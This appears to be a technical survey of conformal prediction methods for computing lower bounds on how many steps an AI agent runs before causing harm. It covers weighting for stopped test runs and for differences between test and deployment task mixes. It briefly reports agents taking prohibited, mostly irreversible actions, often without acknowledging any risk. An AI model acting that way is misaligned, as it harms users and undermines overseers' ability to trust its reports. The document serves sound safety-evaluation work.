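# Conformal lower bounds on time to harm from AI agents, corrected for censoring and for the shift from testing to deployment

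## Time to harm, unfinished test runs and lower bounds

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, runs commands, reads the results and chooses the next action. A conformal lower bound on time to harm is a number of steps, computed before the agent starts a task, with a stated error rate. If the bound is 50 steps and the error rate is 10%, the agent causes harm before step 50 in at most one task in ten. An operator could use the bound to decide how long to let an agent run before a person looks at its work.

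Conformal bounds come from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn the output of any predictive model into a bound with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee holds only if the data behind the bound resemble the cases to which it is applied. Tests of AI agents break this condition because testers stop many runs before any harm has appeared, and because the mix of tasks in testing differs from the mix in deployment. Each problem can be corrected with weighted conformal prediction, which counts some test runs more than others. No published study appears to have applied both corrections to harm from AI agents. The theory therefore comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as death, and the evidence about agents comes mostly from evaluations designed to measure something else.

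### Defining time to harm

The time to harm, T, is the number of steps (or the clock time) until a run of the agent first causes a defined harm. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, give a suitable notation, although the event they track is success at the task. After each step k an auditor, which may be a unit test, a checking program or a second language model, records Y(k) = 1 if the event has occurred and Y(k) = 0 if it has not. Then

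$$T = \inf\{k \ge 1 : Y(k) = 1\},$$

with T = ∞ if the event never occurs. Putting harm in the place of success gives the time to harm. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, measured a quantity of this kind for language models, counting the responses to a prompt up to the first unsafe one.

The definition counts the first harm and ignores any later repair. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also treats a run as unsafe once it has entered a "hazard region" of prohibited actions and unacceptable states, even if somebody restores the environment afterwards. A series of individually permitted actions can also add up to an unacceptable state, so an auditor that checks actions one at a time will miss some harms. A practical reason to ignore repairs is that many unsafe actions can't be undone. *Locating Hidden Failures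 Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which includes a safety audit of long agent runs, lists 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible. The agent had acknowledged no risk in 97% of the 65, so its own account of a run is a poor way to detect harm. The number of unsafe actions found depended on which language model judged the runs, so any measured T also depends on the judge.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a blocked attempt counts as harm. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, cites a study in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so counting blocked attempts doubles the harm rate. The unit of time matters just as much, because a bound in one unit does not convert into a bound in another. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January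 2025 and September 2026 and found 17 different units for counting an agent's attempts, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time.

### Runs that stop before any harm

Agent runs cost money, so testers limit their length. The censoring time, C, is the point at which observation of a run stops. If harm occurs before C, the tester observes the time to harm, T. If C comes first, the tester knows only that no harm had occurred by then, and statisticians call the run right-censored. In either case, the tester records the smaller of the two times, min(T, C), and which one it was. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) treats agent episodes this way. The event is the first step at which the agent makes a claim that ends the episode, and an agent that reaches the 20-step horizon without claiming is right-censored at 20.

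In medicine, the censoring time is often unknown for patients who die, because nobody can say when they would have left the study. Step limits are easier to work with because the tester sets the limit in advance and knows it for every run, including runs that ended early in harm. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) calls this type I censoring and describes it as the setting of the first conformal methods for survival data.

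A run that finishes its task safely should be treated differently from one that hits its limit. Suppose an agent with a limit of 100 steps completes its task at step 30 and has done no harm. Nothing remains to observe, so T = ∞ and C = 100. This excludes harm that surfaces after the run, such as a bug that brings down a server a month later, which would need a different measure of time. Bouke makes the same distinction, treating approved completion and safe stopping as endings that compete with harm, and only an exhausted budget as censoring. In 79 of the 102 evaluations, however, the reported results did not separate running out of budget from failing the task, so a reader cannot work out how many agents were still running at any given step.

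### Why the target is a lower bound

Write X for the covariates, meaning everything on record about a task and its setting before the run starts. A lower bound L(X) is a time computed from X such that

$$P(T \ge L(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where α, the miscoverage, is the allowed share of deployment cases in which harm comes before the bound. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) describes a bound of this form as the typical goal of conformal work on survival times. A bound of zero always satisfies the inequality, so the aim is to find the latest bound that still does.

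Most test runs of a reasonably safe agent end without harm, which rules out most summaries of T other than a lower bound. If 95% of runs never cause harm, the median of T is infinite, and so is any upper bound that must hold 90% of the time. An average would depend on guesses about what unfinished runs would have done later. A tester can check whether a lower bound of 50 steps held in a run by watching only the first 50 steps, because it doesn't matter whether harm would have come at step 400 or never.

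*Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021), which brought conformal methods to censored survival times, also gives a practical argument for lower bounds, using hospital patients as the example. A low bound signals either high risk or a lack of data on similar patients, and the patient deserves attention in both cases. The same reasoning applies to an agent about to start an unfamiliar kind of task. However, a low bound is weak evidence of danger, since a lack of data alone can produce one.

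### Split conformal prediction

The standard way to get such a bound is split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents in general form. The procedure below applies it to time to harm and assumes for now that every run lasts long enough.

1. Fit a model on one set of test runs. For covariates x it returns a guess q(x), for example an estimate of the time by which 10% of such runs have caused harm. Any model will do.
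2. Take n further runs that played no part in the fitting. These are the calibration runs. Choose a cutoff, say 100 steps, and replace each T by the smaller of T and 100, so that runs without harm get a finite number. A lower bound on this capped time is also a lower bound on T.
3. Give each calibration run the score S = q(X) − min(T, 100). A high score means that harm came early relative to the model's guess.
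4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it s.
5. For a new task with covariates x, report L(x) = q(x) − s, or zero if that is negative.

The last two steps shift all the model's guesses by the same amount, just enough that the shifted guesses would have been valid lower bounds for slightly more than 90% of the calibration runs (for α = 10%).

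A small example shows why this gives a guarantee. With 19 calibration runs, α = 10%, and a crude model that makes the same guess for every task, k = 18 and the bound is the second-earliest time to harm among the 19 runs. A new deployment run brings the total to twenty. If the twenty runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely, then the new run is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to twentieth by time to harm. The bound fails only if the new run ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%.

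The general proof uses the same counting argument. Under exchangeability, the new run's score is no higher than the k-th lowest calibration score with probability at least k/(n + 1), and k was chosen to make this at least 1 − α. The proof doesn't require a good model or a known distribution of harm times. A bad model makes the bound less useful, though, because the common shift has to be large enough to cover the model's worst errors. If no two scores tie, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties do occur here, because the cap gives many harmless runs the same time, but they can only make the bound more cautious. With α = 10% and fewer than nine calibration runs, k is larger than n and the only valid bound is zero.

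### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee just derived, called marginal coverage, is an average over all the randomness in the procedure, including the draw of the calibration runs. An operator has one calibration set and will use it many times, and the true coverage for that set may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how this coverage is distributed when the runs are independent draws from one population (a stronger condition than exchangeability) and no scores tie. If (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, coverage follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With α = 10%, the standard deviation is a little under one percentage point for 999 calibration runs and about three points for 99, so an unlucky operator with 99 runs could easily have only 85% coverage. Operators can correct for this by running the procedure at a slightly smaller α, chosen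 so that coverage for their calibration set is at least 90% with, say, 95% probability. Davidov and colleagues state their guarantee in this stronger form.

A bound can also meet its target on average while failing too often on one kind of task. Suppose harm comes within 50 steps in 2% of short tasks and 20% of long ones. If nearly all tasks are short, a lower bound of 50 steps for every task easily meets a 10% target on average, but it fails on long tasks at twice the permitted rate. When the kinds are few and fixed in advance, a simple fix is to compute a separate quantile from the calibration runs of each kind. Each kind then needs at least about 1/α calibration runs.

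Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee at every value of a continuous covariate. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method with such a guarantee for all distributions must, at any given x, include each possible outcome in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. Harm at the first step is a possible outcome, so for α = 10%, the lower bound would have to be at or before step one at least 90% of the time.

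### Where exchangeability fails

All of this assumed complete runs and a deployment case from the same source as the calibration runs. With agents, neither holds.

One way to handle stopped runs is to count every stop as harm. The resulting bound is valid, since the recorded time is never later than T, but it can be far too cautious. Candès and colleagues work out the case in which T and C are independent and both follow exponential distributions. If harm takes 1,000 steps on average and testers stop runs after 100 steps on average, the best possible 10% bound under their formula is about 105 steps, while the bound that counts stops as harm is about 10. The opposite approach, assuming that a stopped run would never have caused harm, is dangerous because it overstates the time to harm. A third approach is to keep only the runs that had a long enough limit, so that the capped time is known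 for each. But the runs with long limits may not be typical. Candès and colleagues note that patients with long follow-up tend to be healthier than the rest. For agents, the difference probably arises because long, complicated tasks are expensive to run, so testers cut them short more often.

The other failure would remain even if every test ran to the end. A test suite contains the tasks its builders could write and grade, but users bring whatever they need done. If users bring more dangerous tasks, a deployment case is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration runs, and the counting argument no longer holds.

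An invented example shows how large the error can be. A developer has 1,000 calibration runs, 900 on short tasks and 100 on long ones. In deployment, 40% of tasks are short and 60% are long. The cutoff is 100 steps. The developer gave 80% of the short-task runs a limit of at least 100 steps, but only 10% of the long-task runs. Within each type, the limits did not depend on how the runs were going. The cutoff therefore leaves 720 short-task runs and 10 long-task runs. As above, harm occurs within 50 steps in 2% of short-task runs and 20% of long-task runs.

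| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration runs | 900 | 100 |
| Runs with a limit of at least 100 steps | 720 | 10 |
| Share of usable runs | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Share of deployment | 40% | 60% |
| Harm within 50 steps | 2% | 20% |

The 2% and 20% figures both cover only the first 50 steps, so the gap between them does not arise merely because long tasks leave more time for something to go wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives some evidence that task length can affect early steps, though for mistakes rather than harm. In each of four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions of the task shared. Task length should therefore be a covariate, at least where the tester can record it before the run starts.

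A developer who simply counts the usable runs expects harm before step 50 in 14.4 of the 720 short runs and 2 of the 10 long ones, or 16.4 of 730 (about 2.2%). A lower bound of 50 steps therefore appears to fail far less often than the permitted rate of α = 10%. Its true failure rate in deployment is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%, which is above 10% and nearly six times the estimate. Long tasks account for 12 of those 12.8 percentage points, but the developer has only ten usable long runs.

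## Censoring weights: correcting for test runs that were stopped early

As the previous section explained, a developer can get a valid bound without any weights by calibrating on the recorded time, min(T, C), which counts every stop as a harm. To see why this bound is often far too low, suppose that T and C are independent given the covariates. Then

$$P(\min(T, C) \ge t \mid X) = P(T \ge t \mid X)\,P(C \ge t \mid X),$$

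and the whole product has to stay at 90%. If testers stop 10% of the runs of every kind by step 30, the bound stays at about 30 steps even for an agent that never causes harm. The loss disappears only when limits are generous. With no stops before step 100, min(T, C) and T agree up to step 100.

Candès and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this for free. A bound that is valid for T under every distribution with independent censoring must also be a valid bound on min(T, C). To do better, a developer has to know, or estimate well, how long the limits were for each kind of task. Write

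$$G(t \mid x) = P(C \ge t \mid X = x)$$

for the probability that a run with covariates x has a limit of at least t steps. Censoring weights are mostly reciprocals of G, and the main methods differ in the time t at which they evaluate it.

### A fixed cutoff

The method of Candès and colleagues starts from a cutoff c. The developer keeps only the calibration runs with C ≥ c and replaces T by min(T, c), which is known for every run that remains. This selection changes the mix of tasks. If T and C are independent given X, it doesn't change how harm arises within one kind of task:

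$$P(\min(T, c) \ge t \mid X,\, C \ge c) = P(\min(T, c) \ge t \mid X).$$

The cap at c is essential. Without it, a harmless run's recorded time would be its own limit, so the selected runs would have later recorded times than the rest, even among runs on the same kind of task.

Only the covariate distribution is still distorted. The share of tasks with covariates x among all runs is P(C ≥ c)/G(c | x) times their share among the kept runs. The numerator is the same for every run, so it cancels and leaves the censoring weight W(x) = 1/G(c | x).

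Only the fourth step of split conformal prediction changes. Each kept run i gets the share

$$p_i(x) = \frac{W(X_i)}{\sum_j W(X_j) + W(x)},$$

where the sum runs over the kept runs, and the new task gets the remainder, W(x) divided by the same total. Then s(x) is the lowest score such that the runs scoring at or below it have a combined share of at least 1 − α. The bound is q(x) − s(x), limited to the range from 0 to c. With equal weights this is the old rule of taking the score in position k. If the new task's own share exceeds α, no score qualifies and the bound is zero.

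In the invented example from the previous section, 80% of short-task runs and 10% of long-task runs had a limit of at least 100 steps. The weights are therefore 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.1 = 10. The 720 usable short-task runs now count as 900 and the 10 usable long-task runs as 100, which restores the original 90/10 mix. The estimated rate of harm before step 50 becomes

$$\frac{14.4 \times 1.25 + 2 \times 10}{900 + 100} = \frac{38}{1000} = 3.8\%,$$

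compared with 2.2% from the unweighted count. This is the correct figure for the test suite (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%). A bound of 50 steps easily meets a 10% target there. Even if the new task is a long one and its share counts as a failure, the total is 48/1,010, or 4.8%. The failure rate in deployment is still 12.8%, however, because censoring weights restore the mix of tasks in testing and users bring a different mix. The estimate is also fragile. Each harm among the ten long-task runs moves it by a full percentage point.

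A later cutoff allows later bounds but leaves fewer runs, and those runs have larger weights. Candès and colleagues choose the cutoff without using the calibration runs. They try a grid of cutoffs on part of the training data, compute the bounds on the held-out quarter, and keep the cutoff with the highest average bound. In their simulations, this method's coverage was almost exactly the 90% target. The Cox model and other standard survival methods mostly fell below the target, and bounds on min(T, C) were close to zero.

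They also applied the method to 14,861 people with Covid-19 in the UK Biobank, of whom 484 had died of it. Deaths were about as rare as harm in the example. Most survival times were unknown, so they could not compute the coverage directly, but they could estimate limits on it. Coverage is at least the share of people with min(T, C) ≥ L, and at most one minus the share with an observed death before L. With a 99% target and a cutoff of 14 days, both limits were close to 99%. Someone testing agents can compute the same limits, which differ by the share of runs that stopped before L with no harm.

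### A cutoff that varies with the task

A single cutoff works badly when limits differ greatly between kinds of task. Suppose testers gave every short task 500 steps and every long task 50. A cutoff above 50 discards all the long-task runs, while a cutoff of 50 or less also caps the bounds for short tasks at 50.

Gui, Hore and colleagues (2023), in *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs*, let the cutoff depend on the covariates. A model fitted on separate runs supplies a family of candidate bounds f_a(x), which rise as a goes from 0 to 1. For example, f_a(x) could be the estimated time by which a fraction a of such runs have caused harm. To check whether a candidate held in run i, the tester needs only a limit of at least f_a(X_i). The estimated miscoverage is

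$$\hat\alpha(a) = \frac{\sum_i w_a(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{T_i < f_a(X_i) \le C_i\}}{\sum_i w_a(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_a(X_i) \le C_i\}}, \qquad w_a(x) = \frac{1}{G(f_a(x) \mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the weighted number of runs whose limits are at least as long as the candidate bound, and the numerator is the weighted number of those in which harm came before that bound. The weights correct for early stopping because independence gives P(T < f_a ≤ C | X) = P(T < f_a | X) G(f_a | X), and multiplying by w_a removes the second factor. The method reports the candidate with the largest a such that the estimate is at most α at that a and at every smaller one. Checking the smaller values is necessary because the set of usable runs changes with a, so the estimate can fall as the candidate bounds rise.

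This method makes better use of short runs than a fixed cutoff does. A cutoff of 100 steps discards a run with a limit of 60, even though that run shows whether a 50-step bound held. The weights still become very large if a candidate bound exceeds nearly all the limits for some kind of task. Gui and colleagues therefore cap each candidate at a time that is within the limits of at least a share 1/log n of similar runs. With n = 1,000 calibration runs, this keeps the estimated weights at or below 6.9. In simulations, the uncapped version gave erratic bounds in two of the four settings with a single covariate. The capped version gave less cautious bounds than a fixed cutoff in three of those four.

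The guarantee is the stronger kind, which holds for a given calibration set with probability 1 − δ, but it is loose. With 1,000 calibration runs, δ = 5% and exact weights all equal to one, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is 9.5 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees only about 80% coverage. If the largest weight is 6.9, the allowance is about 50 points. For calibration sets of this size, the simulations are much better evidence than the theorem.

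### Weighting the observed harms

Another approach uses the harms themselves. A harm at step 40 appears in the data only if the run had a limit of at least 40. If half of similar runs had such a limit, each observed harm at step 40 should count twice. The weight is thus 1/G(T | X), evaluated at the time of harm. Yi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Survival Conformal Prediction Under Random Censoring*, use weights of this kind to build two-sided intervals for survival times. For a lower bound L, the corresponding estimate of miscoverage is

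$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{T_i \le C_i,\; T_i < L(X_i)\}}{G(T_i \mid X_i)}.$$

A harm at step 10 contributes to the estimate even if the run's limit was 20. For a run that ended in harm, the estimate requires only the function G, not the run's limit. *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (2025) applies the same idea to p-values for survival past a given time. These p-values are valid in large samples if the estimate of G converges to the true G.

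Dividing by n matters a lot for agents because many runs end without harm. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* gives a coverage estimator that instead divides by the total weight of the observed events, which makes sense for deaths because every patient eventually dies. If 1,000 full-length agent runs include 38 harms in the first 50 steps and 22 later ones, dividing by n gives a 3.8% failure rate for a 50-step bound, whereas dividing by the number of harms gives 38/60, or 63%.

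*Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) divides by n. It also requires the chance of follow-up to the end of the period of interest to stay above some positive constant for all covariates. For agents, that period has to end at a fixed step, because every test has a finite limit and no weight can make up for harms that might come arbitrarily late.

### When the censoring time is missing for some runs

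Both cutoff methods use the censoring time C to decide which runs to keep, so C must be known for every run, including those that ended in harm. A step limit set in advance makes this possible, but if crashes or users stop the runs, nobody can say when a run that ended in harm would otherwise have been stopped.

*Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to avoid this problem. "Focused calibration" uses only the cases with an observed event and weights each by 1/P(T < C | X), a probability that any classifier can estimate from the data. The resulting miscoverage estimate is too high, because an early event is more likely than a late one to come before the censoring time. For an agent that rarely causes harm, this method would be nearly useless, because it drops all the harmless runs and so gives the same 63%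 as before. "Fused calibration" adds stopped runs where counting stops as events appears to give a lower estimate. It remains valid even if the classifier that makes this choice is wrong. When harms are rare, its bound would probably be close to the bound on min(T, C).

In *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data*, Sesia and Svetnik (2024) fill in the missing censoring times instead. They fit a model of C given X, draw a plausible censoring time from it for each case that ended in an event, and then calibrate as if every C had been observed. In a *Biometrika* paper on prediction sets for censored survival times, Farina, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Kuchibhotla (2026) avoid needing the missing times by weighting observed events, as in the previous subsection. Both approaches have guarantees that hold only in the limit of large samples.

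| Method | Runs it uses | Weight | Needs C for every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops counted as harm | all | none | no |
| Fixed cutoff | $C \ge c$ | $1/G(c \mid X)$ | yes |
| Varying cutoff | $C \ge f_a(X)$ | $1/G(f_a(X) \mid X)$ | yes |
| Observed harms | $T \le C$ | $1/G(T \mid X)$ | no |
| Focused calibration | $T < C$ | $1/P(T < C \mid X)$ | no |

Candès and colleagues separate the planned end of a study from unplanned losses, and this simpler approach may be enough for agents. A developer can count crashes and other unplanned stops as harm and use weights only for the step limit, which is always recorded. A lower bound on the time to harm or crash, whichever comes first, is also a lower bound on the time to harm. The limit must be independent of both harm and crashes given X, but harm and crashes can depend on each other in any way. If unplanned stops are rare, counting them as harm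 makes the bound only slightly more conservative.

### Double robustness

The fixed-cutoff bound depends on a model of the limits (G) and a model of the harm times (q). Candès and colleagues prove that the bound is approximately valid in large samples if either model is accurate, a property called double robustness.

If G is accurate, the weighted runs have the right mix of tasks, and the calibration step corrects for errors in q. If instead q is accurate, q(x) is close to the time by which 10% of runs with covariates x have caused harm, so about 90% of scores are at or below zero for every kind of task. Giving some kinds too much weight doesn't change that share, so s(x) is near zero and the bound is near q(x). The bound is then approximately valid for each kind of task as well as on average. Gui and colleagues and Davidov and colleagues prove similar results for their methods.

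An agent developer should rely mainly on the model of the limits, because harms are too rare for the data to reveal much about their timing, whereas the tester chose the limits and may know G exactly. If both models are poor, there is no guarantee. Double robustness also offers no protection if T and C are dependent given X, since both halves of the argument assume they are independent.

### Missing weights and wrong weights

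Yang and Zhao (2026), in *When does conformal calibration need censoring weights?*, measured the effect of omitting the weights or getting them wrong. For each patient, the method predicts a set of possible outcomes at a fixed horizon, such as death from cancer, death from another cause, or neither, instead of a lower bound on time. Their coverage figures therefore don't apply to time to harm, but selection distorts the sample in the same way.

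They first dropped every patient whose outcome at the horizon was unresolved and calibrated on the rest without weights, using the true outcome probabilities as the model. The nominal coverage was 0.900. Actual coverage was 0.8723 in a design where 22% of patients had no event by the horizon. Where 54% had no event, coverage was too high, between 0.9053 and 0.9380 depending on the amount of censoring. Patients with no event need the longest follow-up to resolve, so they are the most likely to be dropped. If their outcome is the easiest to predict, the remaining patients are harder to predict than the population and the prediction sets become too large, while the sets become too small if it is the hardest. Correct censoring weights kept coverage between 0.9005 and 0.9054 throughout.

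Within one kind of task, using only the resolved runs without weighting them makes a lower bound too low, which is safe. A run with harm at step 10 needs a limit of only 10 steps to be resolved, while a harmless run needs the full length, so the resolved runs contain too many early harms. Yang and Zhao give this explanation for the finding of Farina and colleagues that unweighted lower bounds over-covered in every setting they ran. Differences between kinds of task can make the bound too high, which is dangerous. In the worked example, discarding the runs with short limits removed 90% of the long, risky tasks but only 20% of the short ones, which cut the estimated failure rate from 3.8% to 2.2%.

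Using the wrong censoring model can be as bad as not correcting for censoring. In another simulation, 40% of patients belonged to a group with a 10% chance of full follow-up, and the rest to a group with a 90% chance. Weights from a single censoring curve for all patients gave coverage of 0.8294, the same as using no weights. Separate curves for the two groups raised it to 0.9496. The agent developer would make the same mistake by weighting every run by 1/0.73 because 73% of all runs had a limit of at least 100 steps. Equal weights would leave the estimate at 2.2%. The mistake doesn't always have such a large effect. On a registry of 238,057 breast cancer patients, replacing a single curve with one for each year of diagnosis changed estimated coverage by only 0.0011.

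Yang and Zhao also prove a floor. With an estimate Ĝ in place of G, coverage in their problem is at least 1 − α − Δ, where

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{G}{\hat G} - \kappa\right|, \qquad \kappa = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{G}{\hat G}\right].$$

Here G and Ĝ are the true and estimated probabilities of follow-up to the event or the horizon, whichever comes first. The penalty Δ is the share of the total weight assigned to the wrong cases. With the developer's fixed cutoff, equal weights put 98.6% of the total on short tasks when the correct share is 90%, so Δ is 8.6 percentage points and a 90% target guarantees only 81.4%. In the simulations, Δ ranged from 0.0035 to 0.2371. A hospital cannot compute Δ from its own data because Δ depends on the true G. A tester who assigns limits by a known random rule has the true G, so the penalty is zero.

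### Whether stopping is independent of harm

Even with the correct G, the weights may not correct for censoring if T and C are dependent given X. Independence means that among runs with the same covariates, those with long limits are neither safer nor more dangerous than those with short ones. Testers can't check this from the recorded data, because they don't see what a stopped run would have done next, so they have to judge it from the reasons runs stop.

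With a fixed step budget, the assumption holds by design if the tester sets the budget before the run and the covariates include everything that influenced the choice. If the tester gives shorter limits to tasks that look messy and doesn't record messiness, the assumption can fail. It is also more likely to fail when the budget is in tokens or money but T counts steps. A struggling agent may write more text per step, run out of tokens after fewer steps, and also be more likely to do damage. Measuring T in tokens would solve this.

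Users who abandon failing runs create a more serious problem. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 otherwise similar runs go badly. If nobody intervened, 40% of these would cause harm within 50 steps, as would 2.5% of the other 800, so the true rate is 10%. At step 20, before any harm has occurred, users abandon 150 of the 200 bad runs. Of the 850 runs that continue, 20 bad ones and 20 others cause harm, so the estimate is 40/850, or 4.7%. Weights based on X cannot correct this, because nothing recorded before the start distinguishes the bad runs.

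A log of what happened during each run can help correct this bias. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* lets the probability of censoring depend on a patient's history up to that point. If the log shows which runs were going badly at step 20, each of the 50 bad runs that continued gets a weight of 4, and the estimate returns to (20 × 4 + 20)/(50 × 4 + 800) = 10%. This works only if the log records whatever made users give up. Abandonment can also bias the estimate upward, for instance if users mostly abandon agents that are stuck and doing nothing.

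The assumption fails completely when a monitor stops runs because harm looks near. A perfect monitor would stop every dangerous run one step before the harm. The data would then contain no harms, and every weighted estimate of the failure rate would be zero. Using the run history doesn't help, because no run continues after an alarm, so there are none to weight more heavily. The cautious choice is to count each of the monitor's stops as a harm. The tester could also change the stopping rule so that a random share of runs continue in a sandbox after an alarm.

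Average coverage can look acceptable even when this kind of dependence lowers coverage for one type of event. Yang and Zhao simulated patients who left the study earlier if they were going to have an event from one cause. Overall coverage stayed within 0.016 of the nominal 0.900, but coverage for that cause fell from 0.821 to 0.681. An agent developer who tracks several types of harm should therefore check coverage for each type separately, at least when one type is more likely than the others to trigger a stop.

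### Stops that are outcomes

A stop is censoring only if the same event would not end the run in deployment. If the operator will deploy the agent with the same monitor, and the monitor's stop is final, then no harm can follow the stop. The stop is then a competing outcome, meaning one that rules out the event of interest. The run gets T = ∞, like a task completed safely, and C remains the original step limit. If the monitor exists only to protect the test servers, its stops are the worst kind of censoring, because they hide harms that would occur in deployment. Abandonment by users is also a competing outcome if customers will give up at the same points as the people in the test, but that is a strong assumption.

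Treating a competing outcome, such as task completion, as censoring makes the bound too cautious. Suppose at every step an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and a 5% chance of completing its task. It causes harm within 50 steps in about 1.8% of runs. An analyst who treats completion as censoring would instead get 4.9%, the risk for an agent that never finishes.

Yang and Zhao tested a related mistake, in which the fitted model treated competing causes of death as censoring. Without censoring weights, coverage fell clearly below the nominal 0.900 in 4 of 48 designs, with a low of 0.8920. In a smaller comparison, the weighted procedure showed no detectable change. Calibration can compensate for this kind of model error because the calibration data are still correct, but not if the tester records the wrong T or C for the calibration runs. The dangerous version of that recording error is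 to enter T = ∞ for a stop that would not happen in deployment, because this treats every harm the stop prevented as one that could never have occurred.

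## Shift weights: correcting for a different mix of tasks in deployment

Censoring weights raised the hypothetical developer's estimate from 2.2% to 3.8%, the correct rate of harm before step 50 on the test suite. The rate in deployment is 12.8%, because long tasks make up 60% of users' tasks but only 10% of the suite. To isolate this gap, suppose all 1,000 calibration runs had a limit of at least 100 steps, so the developer needs no censoring weights.

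### Covariate shift

Write $P_X$ for the distribution of the covariates in testing and $Q_X$ for their distribution in deployment. Under covariate shift,

$$\text{testing: } (X, T) \sim P_X \times P_{T \mid X}, \qquad \text{deployment: } (X, T) \sim Q_X \times P_{T \mid X}.$$

We assume that the distribution of X changes between testing and deployment but the distribution of T given X, the harm mechanism, stays the same. In the example, long tasks are six times as common in deployment but each is just as dangerous as in testing. If this assumption fails, shift weights cannot correct the bound.

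The shift weight is the ratio of the two densities, $v(x) = dQ_X(x)/dP_X(x)$. With only two kinds of task it is a ratio of shares: 0.40/0.90 = 0.44 for short tasks and 0.60/0.10 = 6 for long ones. The 900 short runs then count as 400 and the 100 long runs as 600, which is the 40/60 mix of deployment. Harm comes before step 50 in 18 of the short runs and 20 of the long ones, so the weighted estimate is

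$$\frac{18 \times 0.44 + 20 \times 6}{400 + 600} = \frac{128}{1000} = 12.8\%.$$

A bound of 50 steps therefore misses the 10% target, and the developer has to report an earlier one. If harms are spread evenly over the first 50 steps, the weighted estimate reaches 10% at about step 39.

### The weighted algorithm

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the weighted form of conformal prediction for this problem. Censoring weights with a fixed cutoff are a special case, because keeping only the runs with long limits is itself a covariate shift. The steps are therefore the same as for the fixed cutoff, with v in place of the censoring weight W. The developer has to obtain v without using the calibration runs. The deployment case again gets a share of the total weight, in proportion to $v(x)$. The algorithm places this share at a score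 of infinity because the case's real score is not yet known, so a share above α gives a bound of zero.

Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the bound, so weights of 1 and 13.5 give the same bound as 0.44 and 6. The bound depends on the new task's own weight even if the model makes the same guess for every task. In the example, a short task gets a bound of about 39 steps and a long one about 37, because the long task's own weight of 6 counts as a failure.

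The deployment case needs a share of the weight because the proof treats the deployment run as one of n + 1 cases. Suppose we shuffle it together with the n calibration runs and forget which is which. If case i is the deployment run, the joint density of the data is the product of all n + 1 testing densities, multiplied by $v(x_i)$. The product is the same for every i, so the probability that case i is the deployment run is $v(x_i)/\sum_j v(x_j)$, where the sum is over all n + 1 cases. The deployment run's score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities, so it is at or below their weighted (1 − α) quantile with probability at least 1 − α.

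That quantile depends on the deployment run's own score, which is unknown until the run is over. Replacing the score with infinity doesn't change the cases in which the bound holds. If the true score is above the quantile, raising it to infinity leaves the quantile unchanged, and if the true score is at or below the quantile, the quantile can only stay the same or rise.

Omitting the new task's share of the total weight can be dangerous when the calibration set is small. Suppose the developer had only ten calibration runs from the same 90/10 mix. There is a 35% chance that none of them is long. In that case, a new long task has a weight of 6 out of a total of 10.4, or 57%, so the algorithm reports a lower bound of zero. Without that share, the bound for a long task would be based only on ten short runs.

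Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five covariates and a 90% coverage target. They resampled the held-out measurements to shift two of the covariates by a known amount, and repeated this over 5,000 random splits. Unweighted prediction covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, though coverage varied more from split to split because weighting reduces the effective sample size. When there was no shift, weights estimated by logistic regression gave almost the same results as no weights.

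An operator might prefer to know the probability of harm before each step rather than a single bound. In *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) extended the weights to predictive distributions, which give these probabilities. Their simulations suggest that the extension is well calibrated, but they conjectured its validity without proving it.

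### Estimating the shift weight

Nobody sets the mix of tasks in deployment the way a tester sets the step limits, so v usually has to be estimated from usage logs. If X takes only a few values, the developer can count how often each one occurs in the logs and in the suite. With many covariates, most combinations occur once or never, so developers usually use a classifier instead.

The developer pools n tasks from testing with m from deployment and trains a classifier to distinguish them. Let p(x) be the probability that a pooled task with covariates x came from deployment. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

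$$\frac{p(x)}{1 - p(x)} = \frac{m}{n}\, v(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat v(x) = \frac{n}{m} \cdot \frac{\hat p(x)}{1 - \hat p(x)}.$$

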